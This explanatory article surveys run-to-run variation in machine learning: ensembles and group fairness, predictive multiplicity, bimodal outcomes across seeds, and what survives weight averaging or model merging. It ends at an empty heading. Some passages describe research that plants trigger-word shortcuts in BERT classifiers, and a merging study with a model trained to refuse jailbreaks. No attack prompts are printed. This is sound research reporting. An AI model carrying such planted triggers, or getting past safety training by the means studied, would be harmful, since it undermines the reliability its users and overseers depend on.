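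Churn alone isn't enough to predict whether an ensemble will raise or lower a group's accuracy. When there are two possible answers, two independently trained networks disagree on 48% of cases if each is right with probability 0.6, and also if each is right with probability 0.4. As in Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote of many such networks would nearly always be right at 0.6 and nearly always wrong at 0.4.

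Disagreement between networks could still plausibly explain both results. Networks are likely to disagree on the classes they often get wrong, so a study that selects the weakest classes will tend to find large gains there. Groups defined by gender, age or race have no such link to disagreement, and the advantaged group may have more errors that an ensemble can correct. Measuring churn and both kinds of fairness on the same networks would test this more directly than comparing the two papers.

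### Setting a threshold for each group

Schweighofer and colleagues found that they could reverse the added unfairness without retraining. A classifier normally gives a positive answer when its predicted probability exceeds 0.5. They instead used a 2016 method by Hardt and colleagues, which uses validation data to choose a separate threshold for each group so that a chosen gap between groups falls to a target.

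For age prediction on the FairFace photographs, averaging had widened the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions from 17.3 to 19.4 points. Separate thresholds reduced it to 17.6 points, while accuracy rose slightly from 81.6% to 81.8%. For gender prediction, a stricter target reduced the ensemble's gap between age groups from 14.2 to 5.5 points, while accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 91.1%.

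Ensembles suit this method because their probabilities match observed frequencies better than a single network's do. For single networks, any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gave similar accuracy and the best value varied widely from run to run, whereas the ensembles had a clear best threshold for each group. Giving fairer members more weight in the average brought no significant improvement.

The thresholds didn't transfer well to a new source of photographs. Thresholds chosen on FairFace, with a target gap of 5 points, reduced the gap between age groups on UTKFace only from 18.1 to 11.7 points. The method also requires knowing which group each person belongs to, so it can't help patients like those without chest drains until someone has found and labelled them.

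### Equally accurate models, different answers

Disagreement between models also matters to individuals who belong to no identified group. Two models that are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no decisions can disagree on up to 20% of cases if their errors don't overlap. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. They call a collection of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set, after the Akira Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. One definition includes every model $f$ whose error rate is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of a reference model $f_0$:

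$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)=\{f:\text{err}(f)\le \text{err}(f_0)+\epsilon\}$$

In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) write that a loan applicant refused by one model has grounds to question the decision if an equally accurate model would approve them. They cite earlier work which found that such disagreement between models disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

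Averaging makes the decision more repeatable. Suppose 60% of the models in a Rashomon set would approve an applicant. A lender that picks one model at random would refuse the applicant 40% of the time, but a lender that takes a majority vote of 101 randomly chosen models would refuse only about 2% of the time. Two lenders that each used 101 models would nearly always agree about this applicant.

The applicant would still not know that 40% of equally accurate models favoured refusal, because someone whom every model approves gets the same letter. Averaging removes most of the chance effect of training one model rather than another, but the result still depends on which models the lender includes. Agreement between lenders is also no evidence that the decision is right. A lender that recorded the share of models favouring approval could at least identify the close cases.

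### Sending inconsistent cases to a person

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) proposes a score for deciding which cases a person should review. The score is the distance between the ensemble's average probability and 0.5, minus the average amount by which the members' predictions change when the input changes slightly. Cases with low scores go to a reviewer.

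They tested it on ensembles drawn from 100 fine-tuned language models, including a set of BERT models that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning. With a single BERT model, about 40% of the wrong predictions went unreviewed. This fell to about 25% with three models and 15% with all 100, and most of the improvement came by ten models. The threshold allowed up to about 32% of cases to go to a person, which is a lot of work for reviewers.

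The score can fail to flag a case when only one model disagrees with the rest. If nine models give a probability of 0.99 and one gives 0.01, their average is 0.892. If the predictions also barely change when the input changes, the score is about 0.39. Nobody would review the case at a threshold of 0.25, one of the values that Banerjee and colleagues tried.

### Editing the models until they agree

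Haghighat and colleagues try to remove the disagreement instead. They built sets of 25 models for each of four tasks, including predicting income and predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Simple averaging left their disagreement measures unchanged, but only because those measures compare the individual members, which averaging doesn't alter.

Their most effective method, pairwise reconciliation, takes the two models that disagree most and finds the validation cases where one gives clearly higher probabilities than the other. It then corrects the model with the larger error on those cases, moving its predictions towards the true labels and the ensemble's average. The method keeps the correction only if it reduces the error enough, and applies it to new cases where the same two models disagree in the same direction.

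Across the four tasks, this made pairs of models 91% to 99.8% less likely to differ by more than 0.05. Accuracy changed by −0.7% to +2.6% relative to simple averaging. The edited models disagree too rarely for their disagreement to help find doubtful cases, so anyone who wants to use it that way needs to save the original predictions. The results are reported only for each dataset as a whole, so they don't show whether the corrections helped small groups.

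Another of their methods, outlier correction, could make a hidden failure worse. It finds labels that the models' average prediction strongly contradicts. In the training data, it reverses those labels and retrains the models. In the validation data, it replaces them with the average prediction. This is sensible if the labels are wrong. But if all the networks had learned to rely on chest drains, they might confidently classify an untreated collapsed lung, which has no drain, as healthy. The method would then relabel that patient as healthy in the training data, or count the networks' mistake as nearly correct in the validation data.

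## What do averages over training runs conceal?

Researchers who don't need an ensemble usually train a design once and report its score, or train it a few times and report the mean. Neither figure shows how differently another run might have turned out.

### Why most results rest on one run

The main reason for using single runs is limited computing power. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which tests a preliminary stage of training on artificial languages, uses single runs in its main experiments for this reason. As a check, the researchers trained models with and without the extra stage using three random seeds. The stage raised the average benchmark score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so one run would have been enough to measure that gain. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have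 shown either a loss or a gain.

Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular task, costs much less than training from scratch, but published repeat runs are also rare for fine-tuning. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) surveyed the documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only three models had documented results from more than one training run, and none had a documented failure rate for runs.

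A few training runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs that differed only in their seed. The estimated standard deviation of their accuracy was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The models left out the requested answer line at rates from 3% to 41%. If 30% of runs of a design failed, a set of three runs would include no failures about a third of the time.

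### What changes with the seed

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates a seed's effect on the initial weights from its effect on the data order, using five runs of a 300-million-parameter model for each comparison. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, the standard deviation with both changes would have been about 0.0105. Either change alone therefore seems to produce most of the variation, although five runs are too few to measure such small differences well.

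A good result also depends on the combination of initial weights and data order. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) took ten runs and paired each run's initial weights with the other runs' data orders. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other initial weights.

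### Two clusters among hundreds of runs

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained enough small language models to see the whole distribution of results. They used 200 seeds at each model size for adding numbers and 250 for counting from one number to another. The addition models trained on problems up to length 35 and were then tested on problems of length 40. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with low accuracy and one with high.

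The mean of such a mixture depends on both how many runs succeed and how accurate the successful runs are. The table uses invented numbers, with every successful run at 80% accuracy and every failed run at 0%.

| Model size | Successful runs | Mean accuracy | Most common accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| 3 | 45% | 36% | 0% |
| 4 | 55% | 44% | 80% |
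| 5 | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 6 (largest) | 95% | 76% | 80% |

Between sizes 3 and 4, the mean accuracy rises by 8 points while the most common accuracy rises by 80. Every size-3 run solves either 0% or 80% of the problems, though someone who sees only the mean might think that a size-3 model solves about a third. Someone who trains a single size-3 model can't tell from its result that the chance of scoring 80% was 45%.

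In Zhao and colleagues' addition models, the most common accuracy rose sharply as the models became wider or deeper, while the mean and the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually.

With one run per model size, the same experiment can appear to show either sudden or steady progress. On the counting task, accuracy jumped at one size for seed 93 but rose almost in a straight line for seed 205. The same seed number gives unrelated initial weights in models of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate draws. Among hundreds of such curves, some will look like breakthroughs by chance.

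Researchers have long disputed whether language models acquire some abilities suddenly at a certain size. Zhao and colleagues argue that individual runs do show sudden jumps, but that the size at which a run succeeds is partly luck. They also found a minimum size below which no run learned to add longer numbers. Some runs succeeded at that size, well below the size at which most did.

The mean itself can also jump. In another experiment, models learned to turn English statements into questions. They could learn the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure, or a simpler rule based on word order, which gives wrong answers on the test. When sentences favouring the correct rule made up 10% of the relevant training data, mean accuracy rose from near 0% to about 80%, with some runs learning the correct rule and others the simpler one.

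In the same experiment, mean accuracy is a poor guide to how any one model behaves. At a different data mix, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy because they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100% but some scored 0%, a pattern that could also produce a mean near 70%.

### Why the mean can fall while successful runs improve

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers make a model wider in two steps:

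| Width | Successful runs | Their mean accuracy | Mean over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Medium | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Wide | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |

Failed runs score zero here, so the overall mean is the share of runs that succeed multiplied by the average accuracy of those runs. The mean falls from narrow to medium because the share drops by a third while the accuracy rises by only a seventh.

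Zhao and colleagues found a dip of this kind when they widened their counting models. The mean across all runs fell and then recovered, but the mean among runs above 50% accuracy kept rising. The dip came from a temporary fall in the share of runs above 50%.

In the invented example, a developer who trains several models and keeps the best would prefer medium to narrow despite the dip in the mean. A developer who trains only one would be right to worry about the dip, because the chance of a failed run rises from 10% to 40%.

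The 50% cut-off may account for some of the apparent improvement. If a run falls from 55% to 45%, it leaves the successful group and raises that group's average, even though no run has improved. This matters little when the clusters are far apart, but the failed counting runs were more spread out than the failed addition runs.

### Eighty versions of one language model

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained the whole model further on a mix of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

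They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mix. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0%. At 10%, the runs split into one cluster near 0% and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher.

A score near 0% is worse than guessing because the failed runs didn't produce valid answers. The split therefore mainly reflects whether a run relearned the answer format, and it provides little evidence about the models' knowledge.

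Scoring answers as right or wrong can create an artificial gap between runs, so the researchers also measured the models' loss on the correct answers, which changes continuously with the probability a model assigns to them. The two clusters remained, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). In the addition task, the clusters also persisted under a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the correct answer. Yet the distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 Qwen models had a single smooth peak, so monitoring that loss would not have revealed the split.

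The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around 25% or higher when MMLU data made up 10% of the mix. Its scores split into clusters only when the mix contained less. The detailed results come from 20 seeds per mix, and 20 runs have a 36% chance of missing a cluster that holds 5% of runs.

### Fifty pretraining runs

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the full initial training, called pretraining. They extended Pythia, a set of open language models, to ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run used the same 300 billion tokens of text, but the seed changed the initial weights and how the text was divided into batches.

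Within each model size, most runs reached similar accuracy and passed through the same phases at similar times. Two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both trained models with 410 million parameters, and both had sudden spikes in training loss and lower final scores.

Ten seeds are enough to catch common failures but not to rule out less common ones. If none of ten runs fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 26%. At the largest size, two of the ten runs were outliers, which gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 56% for the outlier rate.

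The choice of summary statistics also matters. The researchers' main accuracy graphs show the median and the middle half of the runs, which two bad runs out of ten barely affect. To find outliers, they looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the mean on any of four benchmarks. This works for one or two unusual runs but not for a larger cluster. Three equally bad runs out of ten would lower the mean and inflate the standard deviation so much that none of them could be more than about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. The researchers also compared statistics of the models' weights during training and found the same two runs.

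Runs with similar accuracy still gave different answers. On two science benchmarks, agreement between each run and the original Pythia model settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. On four-option questions, if the models choose each option equally often, that means two models give the same answer about 62.5% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably comes from questions where such small models are close to guessing.

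Larger models trained from different random seeds may agree with each other more than smaller ones do. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that such models assign to the next token. Late in training, the predictions of larger models moved back towards each other, but those of smaller models never did. The models agreed more on common words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words, so a figure averaged over ordinary text would understate disagreement about rare terms.

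### Differences that benchmark averages miss

Models can have stable benchmark scores across training runs and still differ in specific abilities. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia models, trained with ten different seeds, on narrow skills such as continuing a repeated sequence. At the smaller sizes, some runs learned to repeat the sequence and others never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned to do it, but at different points in training.

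The successful models had learned where to direct attention, which a model uses to look up earlier tokens. When the researchers copied the relevant attention patterns into a checkpoint saved just before a model acquired a skill, most of the missing performance appeared. This suggests that the failed runs lacked a specific mechanism rather than being slightly worse at everything.

Yang and Park found differences that appeared only after fine-tuning. They pretrained 278 small models on statements about the relative positions of cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples in which all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. They tested the models on problems that mixed cities from the two regions.

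The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 models (5.4%) reached 30%. Half the models scored 89% or better on new examples of the kind they had trained on, including many that failed the mixed test. Choosing models by pretraining loss didn't help find the 15, since only two of them were among the 27 models with the lowest loss, close to the 1.5 expected by chance.

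The good runs are the minority here. Someone who trained ten models would have only about a 43% chance of getting even one good run, and might conclude that the design can't generalise across regions. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each, the good and bad models stayed that way and only those near the boundary varied much, so noise from fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the differences.

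They also fine-tuned the ten-seed Pythia models on facts about invented people. The test required combining two facts, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across seeds for the 160-million-parameter models and from 30% to 54% for the 410-million-parameter ones. The two unstable runs may account for the lowest scores among the larger models.

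### What can these studies show about large models?

The Qwen experiment used models up to 1.5 billion parameters, and all runs of the same size started from the same pretrained weights below the final layer. It shows that runs of a language model can split into clusters when they relearn a skill, but not how often separate pretraining runs would do so. The Pythia runs test pretraining directly, but on models hundreds of times smaller than today's large ones. The largest repeated pretraining that van der Wal and colleagues mention is ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the intermediate checkpoints from those runs are not public.

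Some evidence comes from models of intermediate size. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight training runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, each with a different seed. Accuracy on most benchmarks varied greatly between runs, even when they used the same data order and differed only in their initial weights.

Larger models succeeded more reliably in both Zhao and colleagues' addition task and Baherwani and colleagues' tests. If this pattern continues, a very large model should rarely fail to learn skills that much smaller ones learn consistently. Differences between seeds would then matter most for skills near the limit of what the model can do.

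The result of a single large run can also depend on when training stopped. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. One test gave the model arithmetic examples whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, then a question whose answer was not 4. Accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while scores on common benchmarks stayed steady. These results don't measure variation between seeds.

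Large models are easier to fine-tune many times than to train many times from scratch. Choi and colleagues made 2,124 fine-tuning runs of nine models with up to 14 billion parameters, training them to recognise made-up answers. They ran each of 36 combinations of model and training-set size 59 times and counted a run as a failure if its balanced accuracy was below 0.70. Mean balanced accuracy was above 0.70 for 27 combinations, but in 15 of those, more than 10% of runs failed.

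The clearest split was in RoBERTa-large, a small model by current standards. Most of its 59 runs scored about 0.97, but 12 failed. The mean was 0.884, a score that almost no run had. About a third of random five-run samples would contain no failures, so they would have means near 0.97 and small standard deviations.

### How many runs does it take to see a minority?

As with repeated generations, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss a cluster that holds a share $q$ of runs is $(1-q)^n$. To bring that chance down to 5%, a researcher needs

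$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

| Share of runs in the cluster | Runs needed to see at least one | Runs needed to see at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 124 |
| 10% | 29 | 61 |
| 30% | 9 | 19 |

One unusual run shows that the outcome is possible, but it could be an isolated accident. Three unusual runs with similar scores are better evidence of a cluster, but finding three takes about twice as many runs as finding one.

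Choi and colleagues use the same calculation to decide when a researcher can claim that a training procedure rarely fails. With no failures in 59 runs, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. A limit of 1% with 99% confidence requires 459 runs without a failure. Choi and colleagues recommend publishing every run's score, including those of discarded runs, along with the number of failures and an upper bound on the failure rate.

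Such a bound applies only to the procedure and data that produced it. Training Mistral-7B for longer at a lower learning rate, along with other changes, cut its failure rate from 21% to 2%. BERT-base didn't fail in any of its 59 runs on question-answering data, but when Choi and colleagues trained it the same way on dialogues, it failed in 20 of 29.

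## What happens to a behaviour only some models have when their weights are averaged?

A developer with several trained versions of a model can average their weights to get a single new model. The new model takes no more compute to run than any of the originals, whereas an ensemble of ten models takes about ten times as much. Checkpoint averaging combines checkpoints from one training run. Model soups, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, combine models fine-tuned for the same task from the same starting weights, but with different seeds or settings. Model merging usually means combining models fine-tuned for different tasks, in the hope that the result can do all of them.

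Averaging the weights produces a single model, with no individual predictions to compare, so nobody can measure disagreement among the original models unless the developer has kept them.

### Why averaging weights differs from averaging predictions

Consider a network with one hidden unit and two weights, $u$ and $v$:

$$f(x)=v\cdot\max(0,ux)$$

With weights $(u,v)=(1,1)$, the network outputs $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. With weights $(-1,-1)$, it outputs $x$ when $x$ is negative and 0 otherwise. Averaging the two predictions gives $x/2$ for every input, but averaging the weights gives $(0,0)$, and the network with those weights outputs 0 everywhere.

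Averaging weights can reduce a lone model's output more than averaging predictions does, even when no signs conflict. Suppose one of $m$ models has weights $(1,1)$ and the others have $(0,0)$. For a positive input $x$, the average prediction is $x/m$. The averaged weights are $(1/m,1/m)$, and the network multiplies them together, so its output is $x/m^2$. With ten models, averaging weights keeps a hundredth of the lone model's output, compared with a tenth for averaging predictions.

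Averaging can even destroy a function that both networks compute. A network with both of the units above, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, outputs $x$ for every input. Listing the units in the opposite order doesn't change what the network computes, but averaging the two versions gives $(0,0)$ for both units. Matching up the units before averaging solves the problem.

### When the straight path keeps the loss low

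Researchers test whether two models can be averaged by following the straight line between their weights, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and measuring the loss $L$ along the way. The loss barrier, as *BUMP* (2026) defines it, is

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big)$$

Two models with similar losses have linear mode connectivity if this barrier is close to zero.

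Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, write that researchers commonly see mode connectivity when the models shared an early part of their training, or when someone has reordered the units of one model to match the other. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends this matching to transformers, the design behind most language models, which can be rearranged in more ways without changing their outputs. Without shared training or matching, averaging shrinks the weights, because the average of two independent sets of weights with mean zero has half their variance.

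Shared training helps because the models stay close together. Suppose each model starts from weights $\theta_0$ and fine-tuning adds a small change $\delta_i$. If $f$ gives the model's logits, then

$$f\left(\theta_0+\frac{1}{m}\sum_i\delta_i\right)\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_i f(\theta_0+\delta_i)$$

because a small change in the weights changes the logits roughly in proportion. Averaging weights then works much like averaging logits, and the approximation gets worse as the changes get larger.

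This suggests that a behaviour survives if its average shift across the copies is large enough to outweigh the starting model's preference. Suppose the starting model scores a wrong answer 1 logit above the right one, and fine-tuning shifts one copy by 4 logits towards the right answer. Averaging that copy with one that learned nothing about the question leaves a shift of 2, so the right answer still scores higher. Averaging it with seven such copies leaves a shift of only 0.5, so the wrong answer scores higher again. If all eight copies had learned the answer, the shift would still be 4.

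A low barrier doesn't rule out losing a behaviour this way, because the barrier is calculated from the mean loss over a dataset. If a behaviour matters in only one test case in 1,000, averaging the weights can destroy it and barely change the mean loss.

### Text classifiers in separate clusters

Early studies of image classifiers suggested that fine-tuning from the same pretrained model was enough to avoid a barrier. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found exceptions among text classifiers. Their copies of BERT, a small language model from 2018, differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data.

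In one task, models judged whether one sentence follows from another. A diagnostic test included pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat", which share nearly all their words although the second doesn't follow from the first. Juneja and colleagues took the five best and five worst models on this test. They found low-loss paths between models in the same group but barriers between models from different groups, even though they measured the loss on ordinary data.

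The models fell into two clusters. Models in one treated sentences largely as unordered sets of words, while those in the other took account of grammar but relied on other shortcuts. Models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued. Models that recognise paraphrases formed similar clusters.

If a developer builds a soup by adding only models that keep the validation loss low, all its members may come from one cluster. The soup would then probably keep that cluster's strategy, even if the strategy is to ignore word order.

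### Planted shortcuts in *Fuse to Forget*

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, planted faults in models to see whether averaging would remove them. They fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In part of the training data, they inserted meaningless marker words and set the label by a rule about the markers. One rule depended on which marker appeared, and another on which of two markers came first. Each of six models learned a different rule and followed it on more than 95% of test cases.

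Averaging the six sets of weights reduced accuracy on every rule to around chance. The averaged model was slightly more accurate on ordinary reviews than the individual models. A single model trained on all the data kept most of the rules. In another test, two models shared one rule and each had one of its own. Their average kept the shared rule with a small drop in accuracy and largely lost the other two.

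Zaman and colleagues also measured memorisation. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, an older language model, on 3,000 news articles each, including 1,000 that every copy shared. Their measure compares the probability the original GPT-2 assigns to an article with the probability the fine-tuned model assigns to it. A value of 1 means fine-tuning did not change the article's probability, and lower values mean more memorisation.

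| Models averaged | Articles only one model saw | Articles every model saw | One model trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The averaged models forgot much, but not all, of what only one member had been trained on. The average of four models scored 0.76 on such articles, while its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) implies a value of about 1.28 on articles that no member was trained on. Someone trying to find out whether an article was in the training data would therefore still have some evidence. The articles that every model was trained on remained almost fully memorised.

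A third experiment averaged two tweet classifiers, one biased by the writers' age and the other by their gender. The age gap in positive predictions fell from about 9 points to 3 and the gender gap from about 6 to 2, while accuracy fell by less than a point. The researchers chose the mixing proportions separately for each bias, so these figures come from two different averaged models.

Zaman and colleagues attribute the results to where the models store each behaviour in their weights. They used Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight, to compare the weights that two models rely on. An overlap of 1 means the models rely on the same weights to the same degree, and 0 means they rely on entirely different ones. One pair of models had an overlap of 0.81 for judging reviews and 0.69 for their shortcuts, and another pair had overlaps of 0.77 and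 0.68. On this account, averaging preserves a shared skill because both models store it in similar places, and damages a shortcut by mixing its weights with values that serve another purpose.

The difference is in the predicted direction, but the overlap for shortcuts is still large, and the comparison covers only two pairs of models and 200 reviews. Dilution could also explain the forgetting, because in the logit example a behaviour that one model learned is lost regardless of how the models store it.

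### How quickly an unshared skill fades

Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning*, did a similar experiment with images and measured accuracy at many mixing proportions. They pretrained a small network to recognise 100 kinds of object, then trained one copy on images with a small coloured patch whose hue indicated the class. A second copy learned from patches of black-and-white noise in the opposite corner. For comparison, they trained two copies on the same coloured patches.

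| Weight given to the first model | Colour patches, only the first model learned them | Colour patches, both models learned them | No patches (colour and noise models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.6% | 98.5% | 60.9% |
| 90% | 96.3% | 98.3% | 61.0% |
| 70% | 79.0% | 97.2% | 60.9% |
| 50% | 65.0% | 96.7% | 60.9% |
| 30% | 61.6% | 97.2% | 61.2% |
| 0% | 59.4% | 98.5% | 60.8% |

At equal weights, the colour patches added only 4 points to accuracy, compared with 38 in the model that had learned to use them. Accuracy without patches stayed flat throughout, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the loss. The ability to use noise patches was even more fragile. Accuracy on those images fell from 99.7% to 65.5% even with 70% of the weight on the model that had learned them.

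Averaging lost less of the first model's skill when the second model was a later version of the first. Hess and colleagues trained one network on colour patches and then on noise patches, and averaged its weights from before and after the second stage. In an equal average, accuracy with colour patches was 79.7%, compared with 65.0% when the averaged models had been trained separately. Checkpoint averaging may therefore preserve an unshared skill better than merging separate models does, although the later network had also retained a little of the colour skill.

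### Merged language models

Recent results on larger models show similar losses. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately for eight language tasks and averaged the eight models. On four tasks, the merged model's accuracy was within 5 points of that of the model fine-tuned for the task. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 63.2% on recognising duplicate questions, and from 78.9% to 19.7% on WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to. The mean over all eight tasks fell only from 89.1% to 74.6%, which obscures the much larger loss on WNLI.

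WNLI questions have two possible answers, so 19.7% is well below chance. The merged model must have given mostly wrong answers or many that were neither option. On the task of identifying duplicate questions, all five merging methods that Cao and colleagues tried scored exactly 63.2%, which suggests that the merged models gave nearly every pair the same answer. The larger, 14-billion-parameter model also did worse on WNLI after merging, falling from 84.5% to 12.7%.

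In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied which pieces of knowledge survive merging. They took questions that Llama-3.2-3B got wrong and trained a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, to correct each one, which worked for 639 questions. They then merged each adapter with random sets of others and checked whether the model still answered that adapter's question correctly. Corrections survived more often when the original model had given the right answer nearly as high a probability as the wrong answer it preferred, and were most likely to disappear when the right answer had started far behind. This fits the logit example, where a diluted correction can more easily overcome a small initial deficit.

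They report the same pattern for whole tasks, but that evidence is weaker because they scored each task by its accuracy after merging. A task on which the original model already scored 80% could still score about 80% even if merging erased everything the adapter had added.

Averaging weights doesn't always remove a behaviour that only some of the models have. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale and another to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

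| Model | Correct harm ratings | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3% | 28.7% |
| Trained to rate harm | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% |
| Equal average of the two | 12.7% | 81.1% |

The averaged model kept nearly all of the refusals but lost most of the ratings. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the weight changes being four to five times larger in the model trained to refuse. Averaging halves the changes, but half of a large change can still be enough to alter an answer.

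To test this explanation, the researchers retrained the refusal model on far less data, which made large weight changes much rarer. The equal average still rated only 10.5% of prompts correctly, so the size of the changes isn't the whole explanation. Random guessing among the four rating levels would score about 25%, which suggests that the merged model often gave no valid rating, perhaps because it refused instead.

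The causes remain disputed. Cao and colleagues found that measures of conflict between weight changes hardly predicted which merges would fail, while differences between the models' internal representations were much better predictors. Rahamim and colleagues found no clear relationship between the size of the weight changes and how well they survived merging, except that the adapters that survived worst tended to be larger. Size could still matter within a particular pair of models, because two equally large changes can affect the outputs very differently.

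### When is forgetting useful?

Averaging affects skills the same way it affects faults. It removed both the planted shortcuts and the ability to answer WNLI questions because too few of the models had learned each one. Merging models to remove one model's fault is therefore likely to weaken that model's special skills too.

A fault that every member has will usually survive averaging. Models trained on the same data often learn the same shortcuts. If every X-ray classifier in a soup had learned to rely on chest drains, averaging their weights would probably preserve that reliance, however many seeds the developer used.

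The behaviour that only some models have can also come from safety training. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), researchers averaged models trained to follow instructions with the original models they came from. Scores on a test of toxic language got worse as the share of the original weights rose, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. The paper argues that any such mixture is at least as safe as the original model, which is already public. Averaging doesn't guarantee this, because a mixture can behave in ways that neither model does, as the one-unit network shows.

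Averaging weights may also make a fault rare without removing it. Suppose seven models each produce a harmful output about once in 8,000 attempts (log-odds of −9), and an eighth model produces it half the time (log-odds of 0). If averaging the weights acts like averaging logits, the merged model produces the output about once in 2,600 attempts (log-odds of −7.9). A test with 150 generations would miss it about 94% of the time. Averaging the eight models' probabilities instead would give a failure rate of about 6%, which the same test would almost certainly detect.

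### What to test on the merged model

Test results for the members don't apply to the merged model. Even if no member failed on a prompt, the rule of three can't be used to bound the merged model's failure probability. Changing the mixing proportions also creates a new model, which needs its own tests.

Improving the individual models can make the merged model worse. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, found that fine-tuning image classifiers for longer raised the merged model's accuracy at first but eventually lowered it. Choosing the models with the best individual scores is therefore not a reliable way to build a merged model.

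A developer needs to test the merged model on every task a member was supposed to contribute and report each score separately. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) gives the worst task's score alongside the average, which would have exposed the collapse on WNLI. The tests should also cover refusals, each member's known faults, and abilities the original model had before fine-tuning. Faults the members share need particular attention because merging is least likely to remove them.

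A model's accuracy can stay steady while the way it gets its answers changes. In one of Zaman and colleagues' experiments, one model used a marker word wherever it appeared, while another used it only when a second marker was also present. Both rules give the right answer when both markers are present, so accuracy on those reviews hardly changed as the averaged weights moved from one model's to the other's. Reviews with only the first marker would distinguish the two rules.

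## Is the average of several learned representations a valid representation?

Averaging weights produces a new model. People also leave a model unchanged and average the vectors it uses to represent images or texts. The average vector may be unlike any that the model produces or has learned to handle.

An image generator's decoder turns a vector, called a latent vector, into an image, so a bad average of latent vectors can produce a visibly bad picture.

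### Why random vectors lie on a thin shell

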